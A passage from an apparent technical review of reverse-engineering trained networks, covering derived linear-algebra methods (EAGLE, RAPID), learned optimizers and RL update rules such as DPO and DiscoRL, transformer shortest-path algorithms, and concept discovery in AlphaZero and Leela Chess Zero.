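Older methods were also designed for distributed data. In block Cimmino, each machine computes a correction that would make the current estimate fit its local data, and the machines average their corrections. Once EAGLE has conditioned the data on each machine, its remaining steps reduce the error in the same way. *A Novel Partitioning Method for Accelerating the Block Cimmino Algorithm* (2017) describes the basic method as slow and speeds it up with conjugate gradient. *Distributed Solution of Large-Scale Linear Systems via Accelerated Projection-Based Consensus* (2017) proposes a faster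 method that includes block Cimmino as a special case. EAGLE's advantage in the distributed setting remains uncertain until someone compares it with these methods.

### How much of EAGLE was new?

When the missing block is a single number, EAGLE is the same update as GD++, which von Oswald and colleagues had described three years earlier. Lutz and colleagues acknowledge this but interpret the calculation differently. They object to calling it gradient descent because nobody trained the network to find W, and because it keeps improving the conditioning while it predicts, instead of first preparing the data and then taking a gradient step. Vladymyrov and colleagues had already proved that GD++ converges at this fast rate.

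The conditioning step is older still. With η = 1/3 and rescaling after each step, as in the example above, it becomes

A ← ½(3I − AAᵀ)A,

which Lutz and colleagues identify as exactly a Newton–Schulz iteration. It is a close relative of Schulz's 1933 formula for inverting a matrix.

People already use this family of methods widely. *ExpertMuon-Compass* (2026), a paper on training large networks, applies a similar polynomial to a matrix's singular values five times in a row. *Fast and Stable Triangular Inversion for Delta-Rule Linear Transformers* (2026) analyses Schulz's inversion formula for use inside language models. Both techniques predate EAGLE.

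Only the way EAGLE combines these parts is new. It extends GD++ to larger missing blocks, has each machine condition its data locally while sharing only C and D, and adds a guarantee for the distributed case. Researchers did get this by examining weights, and the result runs as ordinary code. The combination is useful, but it isn't strong evidence that the network found a principle people lacked. Lutz and colleagues published the work at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but nobody outside the group appears to have replicated the extraction or adopted the algorithm in numerical software.

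### RAPID

In November 2026, the same group published a stronger candidate in *A Transformer-Derived Iterative Preconditioner* (Lutz, Haris and colleagues). They trained a 30-layer transformer with softmax attention to solve systems of 15 linear equations. As the data passed through its layers, the typical condition number of XXᵀ fell from about 3,000 to less than 10, although training rewarded only correct predictions. When the researchers replaced the weights in every layer with two numbers, the simplified network's predictions still closely matched the original's (R² above 0.98).

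They developed this into RAPID, a preconditioner, which makes a system of equations easier for another method to solve. It works on symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues are all positive. At each step, RAPID mixes the coordinates at random. For each row i, it then finds the smallest off-diagonal entry, say in column j, and adds a small multiple of row j to row i. It does the same to the columns.

A 2 × 2 matrix shows why this can help. If its diagonal entries are 2 and its off-diagonal entries are −1, the eigenvalues are 1 and 3, so the condition number is 3. Adding 0.2 times each row to the other, then doing the same with the columns, changes the eigenvalues to 1.44 and 1.92 and lowers the condition number to 1.33. If the off-diagonal entries were +1, the same operation would raise the condition number from 3 to 6.75. RAPID therefore looks for the smallest entries and keeps mixing the coordinates,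 which can produce negative entries where there were none.

Part of RAPID came from the researchers rather than the network. Its random mixing comes from the random rotations they built into every layer during training to stop the network from relying on arbitrary coordinates. They later replaced these rotations with a kind of mixing that takes less computation. The network learned the correction between rows, but it added a weighted mixture of many rows, and the researchers chose to keep only one. They describe the correction as new, and its connection to an existing method is less obvious than EAGLE's. But the paper is recent, and specialists in numerical analysis have had little time to look for earlier versions.

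RAPID works far outside the settings in which the network was trained. On artificial matrices with 1,024 rows and a condition number of 10,000, 500 steps reduced the condition number to between 5 and 6 on average. RAPID also improved the conditioning of all 31 matrices tested from a public collection of engineering and scientific problems. The average number of conjugate-gradient iterations needed to solve linear systems with these matrices fell from 266 to 145 after 100 RAPID steps, and to 41 after 500.

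The researchers also proved that an idealised version can bring any matrix of the right type to any fixed condition number. The expected number of steps is roughly proportional to the matrix's size times the logarithm of its initial condition number. The practical version has no such guarantee yet, because the proof requires perfectly random rotations and limits each row to a small block of candidates. That limit makes the method much slower in practice, so after 100 steps the limited version had cut the condition number of test matrices by only 1 to 16 per cent, compared with 43 to 72 per cent for the practical version.

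Each RAPID step takes at least about as much arithmetic as a conjugate-gradient iteration on a matrix with few zeros, so using 500 steps to save 225 iterations takes more arithmetic than it saves for a single system. It could reduce the total work when people need to solve many systems with the same matrix, because they can reuse the prepared matrix. The tests also treated every matrix as dense, although many matrices in applications consist mostly of zeros. Established preconditioners exploit those zeros, but RAPID's mixing destroys that structure. The researchers compared RAPID with simple diagonal scaling and a randomised Nyström method, but not with those preconditioners, and they left a full comparison of running times to future work.

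## Have learned optimizers and path-finding networks yielded usable algorithms?

EAGLE and RAPID came from transformers trained on numerical problems. Training a neural network is also a numerical problem, in which an optimizer adjusts the network's weights to reduce its loss. Most optimizers are formulas that people wrote, but a learned optimizer is itself a neural network. It receives the gradient, which measures how the loss changes as each weight changes, and outputs an adjustment to each weight. If it trains networks better than the usual formulas do, it may contain a method that people could write down and use.

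### Inside a learned optimizer

Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, studied optimizers that carry a list of numbers, called the state, from one step to the next. If h is the state, g the gradient and x the weight being trained, each step computes

h ← F(h, g)

x ← x + w·h,

where training the optimizer sets both F and w. The optimizer handles every weight of the target network separately, each with its own state.

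The researchers trained one optimizer for each of four tasks: linear regression, a standard test function with a curved valley, a small network that separates two crescents of points, and a network with 82,250 weights that classifies handwritten digits. They trained the optimizers to keep the average loss low over the whole run. By that measure, the learned optimizers beat three standard ones (momentum, RMSProp and Adam), even though the researchers had chosen the standard optimizers' settings from 2,500 random combinations. On linear regression, the learned optimizer won because it reduced the loss faster early on, while momentum kept improving late in the run.

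To see what an optimizer was doing, they froze its state and plotted the adjustment against the gradient. For plain gradient descent, the plot is a straight line whose slope is the learning rate. Momentum, which adds the effect of earlier gradients, moves the line up or down. Gradient clipping flattens its ends, so that a huge gradient can't cause a huge step. The learned optimizers' plots showed both effects.

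The researchers also treated each optimizer as a dynamical system and looked for fixed points, which are states that stay put as long as the gradient doesn't change. With the gradient at zero, the state settled at such a point. Close to it, the optimizer behaves almost linearly and splits into independent parts, each of which follows

v ← βv + αg + constant.

This is the formula for momentum. With β = 0.9, a gradient's influence falls to 81 per cent after two steps and about 35 per cent after ten. In some optimizers, β exactly matched the best momentum setting the researchers had found by search.

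People often change the learning rate on a fixed schedule during training. The optimizers for linear regression and digits had learned to do this too. Even without any gradient, their state drifted from its starting point to the fixed point, and the learning rate changed along the way.

The mechanism that Maheswaranathan and colleagues called new adapts the learning rate to the gradients. When they held the gradient constant, the learned optimizer's state had a different fixed point for each nonzero value, and together these points formed an S-shaped curve. Several large gradients in a row pull the state towards one end of the S, where the learning rate is lower. As the gradients shrink, the state returns to the middle and the learning rate rises again. The effect itself is not new, because RMSProp achieves something similar in a different way, by dividing each gradient by the typical size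 of recent ones.

The digit optimizer also used different learning rates for different layers. But it received only gradients, and the researchers warn that it may have been responding to something that varies with depth rather than to depth itself.

This evidence is fairly strong for the separate mechanisms because it comes from the optimizers' own internal dynamics. But Maheswaranathan and colleagues say they lack a complete picture of how the mechanisms work together, so they did not recover an algorithm that someone could run in place of the network. They suggested that fitting equations to the optimizer might produce one. *Symbolic Learning to Optimize* (2022) took a similar approach. It recorded a learned optimizer's inputs and outputs, then searched for a formula with the same behaviour, a method that doesn't require understanding the optimizer's state.

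Nobody seems to have hand-written an optimizer based on the S-shaped curve. Researchers have mostly kept improving the networks that serve as learned optimizers. According to *Celo2* (2026), training the best-known one, VeLO, took 4,000 months of computing on Google's TPU chips. The Celo2 optimizer needed orders of magnitude less computing to train and outperformed VeLO on large tasks, including training a language model with 1.3 billion weights.

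### A learned objective that became a formula

Researchers have had more success with a learned rule for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards instead of correct answers. The agent's policy gives each possible action a probability. After some experience, an update rule raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowers the probability of those that turned out worse. The advantage, A, is the difference between how an action turned out and what was expected, and r is the action's new probability divided by its old one.

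An agent that simply maximised the average of r·A could change its policy drastically on little evidence. The widely used algorithm PPO prevents this by removing the incentive to go further once r has moved a set distance from 1, often 0.2. Lu, Kuba and colleagues (2022), in *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, let a small network learn the limit instead. The agent maximises the average of

r·A − f(r, A),

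where the network computes the penalty f. The penalty can never be negative, and at r = 1 it has to be both zero and flat. Earlier theory guarantees that an idealised algorithm with such a penalty never makes the policy worse and eventually reaches the best one.

They started the penalty close to PPO's and improved it by trial and error. In each round they randomly varied the network's weights, trained an agent with each variation, and shifted the weights towards the variations whose agents earned the most reward. They did this on a single task, controlling a simulated four-legged robot. The result, Learnt Policy Optimisation (LPO), also beat PPO on most of the other simulated robots they tried.

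Because f depends on only two numbers, the researchers could plot it in full. They found two features that mattered. When an action looks bad and its probability has already fallen a long way, LPO pushes the probability back up, which keeps the agent trying the action occasionally. When an action looks good, LPO reduces the incentive gradually as r grows, and almost removes it for extreme advantages, which may be errors in the agent's estimates. They then wrote a formula with both features:

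f = max(0, (r − 1)A − 2 tanh[(r − 1)A/2]) when A ≥ 0

f = max(0, A log r − 0.6 tanh[(A log r)/0.6]) when A < 0.

The function tanh follows its input closely near zero and levels off at 1 and −1, so the penalty is tiny for small changes. If an action's probability has doubled, the incentive to raise it further is still 79 per cent of its original strength when A = 1, but only 3 per cent when A = 5. PPO would have removed the incentive entirely in both cases. When A = −1, the formula pushes the probability down until it reaches about 56 per cent of its old value, and pushes it back up if it falls below that.

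Lu and colleagues named the formula Discovered Policy Optimisation (DPO), which is unrelated to the language-model training method with the same initials. It matched LPO, and it beat PPO on most of the simulated robots. Adding it to an existing PPO program takes only a few lines of code. The formula leaves out a third feature of LPO, sharp spikes near r = 1. Adding them did not improve performance, and the researchers suspect the spikes were an artefact of the network's design.

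DPO therefore works outside the network, which is more than the study of learned optimizers achieved. Its novelty is modest, since a 2020 paper had already added a similar push-back to PPO, and people had long rewarded agents directly for keeping their options open. DPO was new in combining the push-back for bad actions with the gradual limit for good ones. The researchers caution that the rule may suit details of the PPO program they built it on.

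A plot of the network's outputs was enough, so the researchers didn't need its internals in the usual sense. But they did need the learned penalty itself, which nobody could have worked out by watching the robots move.

Plotting a rule becomes impractical when it depends on many quantities. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, used software to search for formulas that imitate learned rules. For LPO, the formulas worked about as well as the network. The search did poorly for an optimizer with eight inputs and failed badly for a more elaborate one called OPEN, often settling on formulas whose output hardly changed. They didn't attempt rules with memory, such as Learned Policy Gradient, from *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020). That rule takes 19 inputs at each step, so a formula covering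 20 steps would need 380 variables.

Goldie and colleagues also asked a language model to propose rules as code, starting from PPO. The proposed rules did worse than LPO on the training tasks but generalised best to new ones, and they were easier to read than the fitted formulas. So studying a trained network may not be the easiest way to get a usable formula for a rule this small.

### DiscoRL

DeepMind's DiscoRL is a far more powerful learned rule, and nobody has reduced it to a formula. *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), the project page for a paper in Nature, describes a network that determines almost the whole update. It takes an agent's actions, rewards and predictions as input, then sets targets for the policy and the predictions. Some of these predictions have no meaning fixed in advance, so the rule can define them in whatever way helps the agent learn.

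The researchers trained the rule by having a large population of agents use it in different games and adjusting its weights in the direction that improved the agents' performance. A version called Disco57 learned from 57 Atari games and then worked on other kinds of game without further adjustment. Disco103 learned from 103 games. The rule beat or was competitive with many existing algorithms, and it improved as the researchers added more games. They published the weights of Disco103, so anyone can train an agent with it. Gaspard (2026) reused the method in *GREMLIN* to train a new rule on sixteen randomly generated environments, and that rule beat an untrained one on all 26 test games.

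Oh and colleagues found that some of the invented predictions track large rewards that are about to arrive, and others track how varied the agent's future choices will be. This explains some of the information the rule uses, but not how the rule turns that information into an update.

Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, calls Disco103's update machinery an "uninspected black box" and tests one part of it, the memory it builds up while an agent learns. In a simple game of catching a falling object, Luo multiplied all the rewards by a constant. With the memory working, the agent learned well at every scale from a thousandth to a thousand times the original. When Luo reset the memory to zero after each update, the agent learned well only at the original scale and above. The memory therefore helps the agent learn when rewards are small.

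Luo also copied memories between runs. An agent with tiny rewards scored 0.02 (on a scale where 1 is perfect play) when Luo kept restoring a memory from a run with huge rewards. It scored 0.53 when the copied memory could change, and about 0.9 with a memory from a run with similarly tiny rewards. These interventions are good evidence of what the memory does, but they don't show the steps involved.

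Luo's tests also traced an apparent advantage of Disco103 to stored data rather than to the rule itself. After the game's controls were reversed, Disco103 recovered much better than DQN, an older algorithm, but the advantage disappeared when both stored the same amount of past experience. In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026), by contrast, a search over learning settings barely changed Disco103's results when an agent had to adapt to new partners. The paper attributes Disco103's unusual behaviour there to the rule, but doesn't identify the mechanism.

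People can copy and run DiscoRL's algorithm, but with DPO they can also explain why each term is there and predict roughly what changing it will do. DPO is therefore better evidence that people can learn a good learning rule from a machine, although DiscoRL is better evidence that machines can discover one.

### The Spectral Line Navigator

Path-finding is a convenient test of reverse engineering because anyone can check the answers exactly. A graph is a set of nodes with edges between some of them, and a shortest path between two nodes uses as few edges as possible. In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) gave transformers a list of edges in random order, followed by a start node and a target node. The transformers had to write out the nodes of a shortest path one at a time.

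The graphs had three to ten nodes and undirected edges. Cohen and colleagues trained on about a million examples and tested on graphs not seen in training. Two-layer transformers learned the task with 99.42 per cent accuracy, but one-layer transformers did not learn it.

The network's first layer gave each edge a position in activation space, and edges close together in the graph tended to be close together there. In the second layer, one attention head attended to the edges touching the current node and another to the edges touching the target. This suggested that the network chose the next edge by comparing positions. The researchers found no sign of the standard methods, which build up distances step by step. To find out what determined the positions, they examined the line graph.

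For example, a graph might have four nodes, A, B, C and D, and edges AB, AC, BC and CD. Its line graph has one node for each edge and links two nodes if their edges share an end. Every pair of edges except AB and CD shares an end, so in the line graph AB and CD have two neighbours each, and AC and BC have three.

The normalised Laplacian is a grid that records these links. It has 1 on the diagonal, 0 for pairs without a link, and −1/√(mn) for linked pairs, where m and n are their numbers of neighbours. For this example, it is:

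| | AB | AC | BC | CD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 1 | −0.41 | −0.41 | 0 |
| AC | −0.41 | 1 | −0.33 | −0.41 |
| BC | −0.41 | −0.33 | 1 | −0.41 |
| CD | 0 | −0.41 | −0.41 | 1 |

An eigenvector of a matrix is a list of numbers that the matrix only rescales, and the scale factor is its eigenvalue. Multiplying this matrix by the list (1, 0, 0, −1) gives the same list back, so that eigenvector has eigenvalue 1. The matrix's other eigenvalues are 0, 4/3 and 5/3, so 1 is the smallest nonzero one. Eigenvectors with small nonzero eigenvalues tend to give similar numbers to closely connected items, which makes them useful as coordinates. Scaled to length 1, the eigenvector with eigenvalue 1 puts AB at 0.71, AC and BC at 0, and CD at −0.71.

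The recovered algorithm, the Spectral Line Navigator (SLN), uses these coordinates to choose each step. To get from A to D, it compares the edges at A with the only edge at D, which is CD. AC is 0.71 away from CD and AB is 1.41 away, so it takes AC. At C, it takes CD, which is at distance zero, and reaches D.

A single eigenvector sometimes isn't enough. To get from A to B, SLN should take the direct edge AB, which touches both nodes and so has a distance of zero. But AC and BC both have the coordinate 0, so the distance between them is also zero, and SLN might go through C by mistake. The next eigenvector puts AC at 0.71 and BC at −0.71, which removes the tie.

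When run as ordinary code, SLN found the shortest path in 99.32 per cent of the test cases. One eigenvector was enough for about 80 per cent of graphs. Cohen and colleagues give no rule for choosing the number of eigenvectors in advance. They report how many each graph needed for SLN to succeed, so the accuracy seems to depend on already knowing the right answer when choosing the number.

### Does the network use it?

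The main evidence that the network follows SLN is a correlation of 0.92, in the network with four attention heads, between distances computed from its edge positions and distances computed from the line graph's eigenvectors. Networks with one or two heads gave a similarly close match on a related measure, but the match was weaker with eight heads.

Those figures average over 100 versions of each graph, with the edges reordered and the nodes renamed. Averaging was necessary because each token in this kind of transformer receives information only from earlier tokens, so the representation of an edge near the start of the list can't reflect later edges. But the network has to find a path from a single version, where its positions may match the eigenvectors less well.

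Cohen and colleagues also predicted that a network would need at least as many activations per position as the graph has edges, and a ten-node graph can have 45. Networks with 64 activations learned the task and those with 32 failed. Networks with 32 could learn if the graphs had at most 25 edges, but not if they had up to 35. The prediction was right, but other methods that store something about each edge would also need more room for larger graphs. It is also unclear why SLN would need 45 numbers per edge when one is enough for most graphs.

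The researchers did not move an edge's position in activation space and check whether the network then chose a different path. The similar accuracies don't show that the network uses SLN, because any good path-finding method would score close to 100 per cent. SLN is a plausible account of how the network finds paths, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the Clock.

### Merging what each node can reach

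Saparov and colleagues (2024) found a different procedure in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*. They trained six-layer transformers on directed graphs with no loops and up to 41 nodes. The network had to output only the next node on some path to the goal, even if that path wasn't the shortest.

Ordinary random graphs made poor training data because the goal was usually only a step or two away. The researchers generated graphs that required short and long searches equally often and offered no easy shortcuts. Networks trained on these graphs performed the task almost perfectly.

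In the recovered algorithm, each node's position in the network stores the set of nodes reachable from it, and each layer updates all positions at the same time by merging sets. Suppose A leads to B, B to C, C to D, and D to E. If A's position already records that A reaches C, and C's position records that C reaches E, one merge records that A reaches E. The distance covered can therefore double with every layer.

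To check this, the researchers changed individual attention weights to find which ones affected the answer, then altered the input to find what information each of those weights depended on. In nearly all the examples they examined, they could trace an unbroken chain of merges from the start to the goal. They found no such chains in an untrained network. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, although the researchers accept that the network may also use other methods.

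The network didn't use the method as well as it could have, and often merged smaller sets than the ones available. A network trained on searches of up to 12 steps could also do searches of 13 and 14 steps, but not longer ones. As the graphs grew, fewer networks learned the task, and making the networks larger didn't help. Having them write out intermediate steps made the task easier, but they still did poorly on large graphs.

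Parallel algorithms have long used the merging method's doubling to work out which nodes can reach which. The limited reach of doubling may explain why Cohen and colleagues' two-layer networks used a different method. Two rounds of doubling cover only four edges, and their longest paths had nine, so the networks needed another way to estimate longer distances. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) also studies the role of network depth, but it starts from a known algorithm, depth-first search, which follows one route until it fails and then backtracks.

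### Is an approximate path-finder useful?

SLN is more original than the merging method. Cohen and colleagues believe they are the first to use the line graph's Laplacian to find shortest paths. Stefan Steinerberger had published a method in 2020 that used the Laplacian of the graph itself, and Khona and others had found a network that compared the positions of nodes in a similar way. Cohen and colleagues needed the network's internals to find their method, since a list of correct shortest paths does not show that eigenvectors are useful.

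SLN has little practical use so far. Breadth-first search, which visits the nodes one step away, then those two steps away, and so on, always finds a shortest path. In a graph with ten nodes, it checks each of the 45 possible edges at most twice. For the same graph, SLN may have to fill in a 45 × 45 matrix of 2,025 numbers and compute its eigenvectors, and it can still give a wrong answer.

An approximate method can be useful if it is faster than an exact one or can reuse earlier work. SLN's coordinates don't depend on the start or the target, so the same coordinates could be reused to find many paths through the same graph. But exact methods can also store their results, and the grid grows with the square of the number of edges. Cohen and colleagues tested SLN only on graphs of up to ten nodes, and nobody seems to have shown that it works on graphs large enough for exact search to be slow.

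## How were concepts unknown to chess players extracted from AlphaZero?

Path-finding has exact answers, so researchers could look for a complete procedure inside the networks and check its output. Nobody can write down a complete procedure for choosing good chess moves. Strong players calculate, and they use concepts such as king safety, space and active pieces to decide what to aim for. Researchers who studied DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero therefore looked for concepts instead of an algorithm.

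### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero consists of a neural network and a tree search. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each possible next move and the expected result of the game, as a value between −1 and 1. The search tries sequences of moves and replies from the current position. It concentrates on moves with high probabilities, evaluates the resulting positions with the network, and uses those evaluations to update which moves it favors.

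The network starts with random weights and is never trained on human games. AlphaZero plays against itself, and training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to those from the search and its values come closer to the games' actual results. The improved network then guides the search in new games. The version studied in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) was trained for a million steps.

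### Probing for familiar concepts

McGrath and colleagues, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, asked whether AlphaZero had learned concepts that people already use. For each concept, they needed a function that gives the concept's value in any position. For the "bishop pair", the function is 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. They took some functions from the code of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, and wrote others themselves.

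They calculated each function for up to 100,000 positions from human games. Then they trained a probe to predict the function's value from z, the activations of one layer. The probe is a list of weights w, chosen so that w·z is as close as possible to that value. If the probe also predicts the value well on new positions, the concept can easily be read from that layer's activations. They repeated this for every layer and for copies of the network saved at different stages of training.

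Many human chess concepts could be read from the network. Most were hard to find before about 32,000 training steps and then emerged quickly. When the researchers predicted the network's evaluation of a position using only the difference in piece counts between the players, the weights for knights, bishops, rooks and queens settled close to the values beginners learn.

A probe can only find a concept that somebody can already calculate, so probing cannot discover a new one. It also left much of the network unexplained. Probe scores usually stopped rising about halfway through the layers, and some then fell. McGrath and colleagues also split the activations into recurring patterns without labels, but they could not explain most of the patterns in later layers.

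*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) describes a similar decline in a chess-playing network. Its methods detected concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but only 50 to 65 per cent in deeper layers. The paper interprets this as a drift towards "alien representations". Later layers may instead be discarding information that is no longer needed. In AlphaZero, for example, a Stockfish measure called imbalance could be read from early layers but not from the end of the network's main body, and it had almost no influence on the network's value estimate.

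### Contrasting chosen and rejected lines

Schut and colleagues needed a way to find concepts without labels, and they used AlphaZero's search to provide one. For any position, the search contains the line of play that AlphaZero prefers and other lines that it explored and rejected. The researchers assumed that there is a reason for the preference, and that the reason corresponds to a direction v in the network's activations. To find it, they solved this problem:

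minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |v_d|

such that v·z_t⁺ ≥ v·z_t⁻ at every step t up to T.

Here z_t⁺ is the layer's activations at step t of the chosen line, z_t⁻ is the same for a rejected line, and d is the number of activations. The inequalities require the concept to be at least as strong along the chosen line as along the rejected one at every step. The researchers wanted a concept to contain nothing irrelevant, so they minimised the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, which tends to make most of them exactly zero. The problem is convex, so standard software can find the best solution.

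As printed, the inequalities also allow v = 0, which has the smallest possible sum but represents nothing. A working version needs some way to rule this out, such as requiring v·z_t⁺ to exceed v·z_t⁻ by at least 1. With that margin, a made-up layer with only two activations shows how the method works:

| Step | Chosen line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 1) | (2, 2) | (2, −1) |
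| 2 | (5, 3) | (3, 2) | (2, 1) |
| 3 | (6, 2) | (2, 2) | (4, 0) |

The three conditions are 2v₁ − v₂ ≥ 1, 2v₁ + v₂ ≥ 1 and 4v₁ ≥ 1. Adding the first two gives 4v₁ ≥ 2, so v₁ must be at least 0.5. The best solution is v = (0.5, 0), which scores the chosen line 2, 2.5 and 3 and the rejected line 1, 1.5 and 1. The vector (1, 1) also meets the conditions, but it has a larger sum and uses an unnecessary activation. The vector (0, 1) fails at the first step because the second activation is higher there in the rejected line.

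The researchers reversed the inequality for plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece. According to the earlier version of their paper, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), lines were 5 or 10 steps long, and a rejected line had to have a value at least 0.20 lower than the chosen one or clearly fewer visits from the search. This requirement excluded cases where AlphaZero chose more or less arbitrarily between equally good lines. The network represents each position from the viewpoint of the player to move, so the researchers used every second position for concepts that concern only one player.

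The layer Schut and colleagues used most has 16,384 activations, and contrasting the lines from one position gives at most dozens of inequalities. With so few inequalities, some vector will almost always fit, whether or not it corresponds to a real concept. The researchers added rejected lines that branch off later in the chosen line, which narrows the choice but doesn't remove the problem. A direction that encodes "this player is winning" could also satisfy the inequalities, because AlphaZero chooses lines that lead to positions with higher values. The researchers acknowledge that many of their vectors represent familiar concepts or apply to only one position, so the method depends heavily on the filters that follow.

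The researchers first checked the optimisation on concepts with known labels. In layer 19, the inequalities held for 99 per cent of new examples for the presence of a particular piece, 92 per cent for strategic themes from a collection of puzzles, and 76 per cent for concepts from Stockfish's code, where guessing would give about 50 per cent. For the presence of a piece, ten examples were often enough. The researchers also pushed the network's activations slightly towards the vector for a strategic theme, and it then solved more puzzles on that theme. This is evidence that AlphaZero uses those directions when it chooses moves, but the experiment covered only known themes, not the new concepts.

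### Three filters

Schut and colleagues first filtered the positions by comparing two versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training, 75 Elo points apart. They kept only positions where the two versions chose different moves. Elo is the standard rating of chess strength, and by the usual formula a 75-point lead means an expected score of about 0.61 per game, although the 2023 version of the paper gives 0.68. This left 3,974 positions in which the late stages of training had changed AlphaZero's choice, and any concepts behind those changes are likely to be advanced.

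The second filter tested whether each concept could be taught to another network. For each vector, the researchers collected prototypes, which are positions where the vector also separates AlphaZero's chosen line from a rejected one. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 per cent of the prototypes. The researchers trained the student to imitate the final version's move probabilities on some of the prototypes, then measured how often the two versions chose the same move on the rest.

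Students improved much more when they trained on prototypes than on random positions from AlphaZero's games. For the concepts the researchers plotted, 50 passes through a small set of prototypes achieved what would have taken AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play. The prototypes therefore have something in common that a network can learn. But students trained on prototypes also did better than the others when tested on random positions, so part of the benefit came from prototypes being better practice material in general.

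This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts. The researchers attribute this to the rule for choosing the student, so many concepts may have failed because earlier versions already played the relevant positions well, not because a student could learn nothing from them.

The third filter was novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network. For each set, they calculated the main directions in which the activations vary. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector as a weighted sum of the first k directions from each set. The novelty score is

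(error using human games) − (error using AlphaZero's games),

where the error is the squared distance between v and the closest weighted sum. For example, let v = (0.6, 0.8), and suppose human games supply only the direction (1, 0) and AlphaZero's games only (0, 1). The errors are 0.8² = 0.64 and 0.6² = 0.36, so the score is 0.28. A concept passed if its score was positive for every k they tried. This removed a further 27.1 per cent of the concepts that had survived so far. Out of every thousand vectors, then, 24 passed the teachability filter and about 17 passed both.

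### Were the concepts really unknown?

As evidence that AlphaZero has knowledge humans lack, Schut and colleagues measured the rank of its activations, which is the number of independent directions in them. In layer 19, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games, a difference of about 5 per cent. In layer 23, which belongs to the part of the network that proposes moves, it was 6,771 for AlphaZero's games and 6,544 for human games. The researchers attribute the difference to the network's processing rather than to more varied positions in AlphaZero's games, because the rank of the raw positions was slightly lower for AlphaZero's games (728 against 730).

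That reply is only partly convincing. The rank of the input is the number of independent ways the board descriptions vary, and two sets of positions can have the same rank even if one contains many more unusual combinations of pieces. The network responds to combinations, so the unusual ones could raise the rank in later layers. An extra direction in the activations also need not correspond to an idea that anyone could use.

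The novelty filter is also biased in favor of AlphaZero's games. The researchers derived the concept vectors from positions in those games, so directions taken from the same games would tend to reconstruct the vectors better than directions from human games, even if the concepts were familiar to chess players. Extracting vectors from human games in the same way and counting how many pass the filter would show how large this bias is.

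Even an unbiased filter would measure only what occurs in games. Players know some ideas that rarely occur in games because opponents avoid them, and an idea can occur in human games without the players having understood it. A concept that occurs in human games can also pass the filter, because it only has to fit AlphaZero's games somewhat better than it fits human ones. One of the grandmasters who later studied the positions described one of AlphaZero's choices as "technically strong but again within [the] human perspective".

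Schut and colleagues measured novelty numerically because they consider human judgements of it subjective. Any complicated new chess concept will be related to familiar ones, such as giving up material for long-term pressure, and describing it in words will make it sound familiar. They argue that a concept can still be new if it combines known ideas in kinds of position where players wouldn't think to apply them. This standard is reasonable, since much of human chess knowledge also consists of knowing when an idea applies. But it weakens the claim of novelty, because it doesn't require an idea that nobody had before.

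A concept vector also has no name or explanation. In one prototype, White's queen and rooks are aimed at Black's king, and most players would capture a pawn with a rook to continue the attack. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to regroup on the other side of the board, the only way to keep the advantage. The researchers roughly describe the concept as "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", and warn that such labels oversimplify.

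To learn more about what the vectors mean, the researchers built a network of links between the new concepts and known ones, using regression to test whether the strength of one concept in a position helps predict the strength of another. One new concept had strong links to gaining space and to recapturing pieces. In a check on two concepts, students trained on a concept improved more on concepts linked to it than on unlinked ones. However, 29 per cent of all possible links were present, so a typical concept was linked to many others, and listing those links falls far short of explaining the concept.

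The method assumes that networks store concepts as directions, but the successful tests support this only for concepts people already know. It also assumes that one concept explains each plan, although Schut and colleagues accept that a plan may involve several. So there is good evidence that they found groups of positions with something teachable in common, but weaker evidence that each group corresponds to one concept that AlphaZero uses and people lacked.

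### Later work on chess networks

DeepMind has not released AlphaZero's code or network weights, so outside researchers have mostly studied Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on it. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) adapted the comparison of good and bad lines to Leela. It trained a second network to rewrite Leela's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary, rather than solving a separate problem for each concept, and then looked for features associated with better or worse lines.

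In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke down the whole computation of a recent Leela network into such features. They checked what some features represent by writing rules and testing them on positions. A feature for the opponent's knights matched its rule perfectly. When features for complicated tactics were active, their rules held between about 65 and 98 per cent of the time.

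The main example is a position where White can checkmate in one move by capturing on h7 with the queen. Leela's network, used without search, gave this move a probability of only 29 per cent and gave a pawn capture a slightly higher one. When the researchers switched off a feature that detects White's own pawn on g2, the probability of the checkmate rose to 91 per cent. Removing the pawn from the board had almost the same effect. In another test, they made the network represent h7 as defended by a black rook, and the probability fell to 9 per cent.

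These interventions provide much better evidence of how a network uses its features than Schut and colleagues have for their new concepts. But Lin and colleagues could verify only familiar features, such as checks, captures and defended squares, and could not interpret some of the others. Anything new to chess players might be among those.

### Looking ahead without search

Schut and colleagues used the search to identify plans, but the network can also look ahead by itself. McGrath and colleagues saw early signs of this in the worst errors of a probe that predicted Stockfish's overall score. In all 12 of the extreme cases where the probe overestimated White's position, White could capture Black's queen as part of an exchange. The network seemed to have already accounted for the capture, which Stockfish calculates in its search rather than in its scoring formula.

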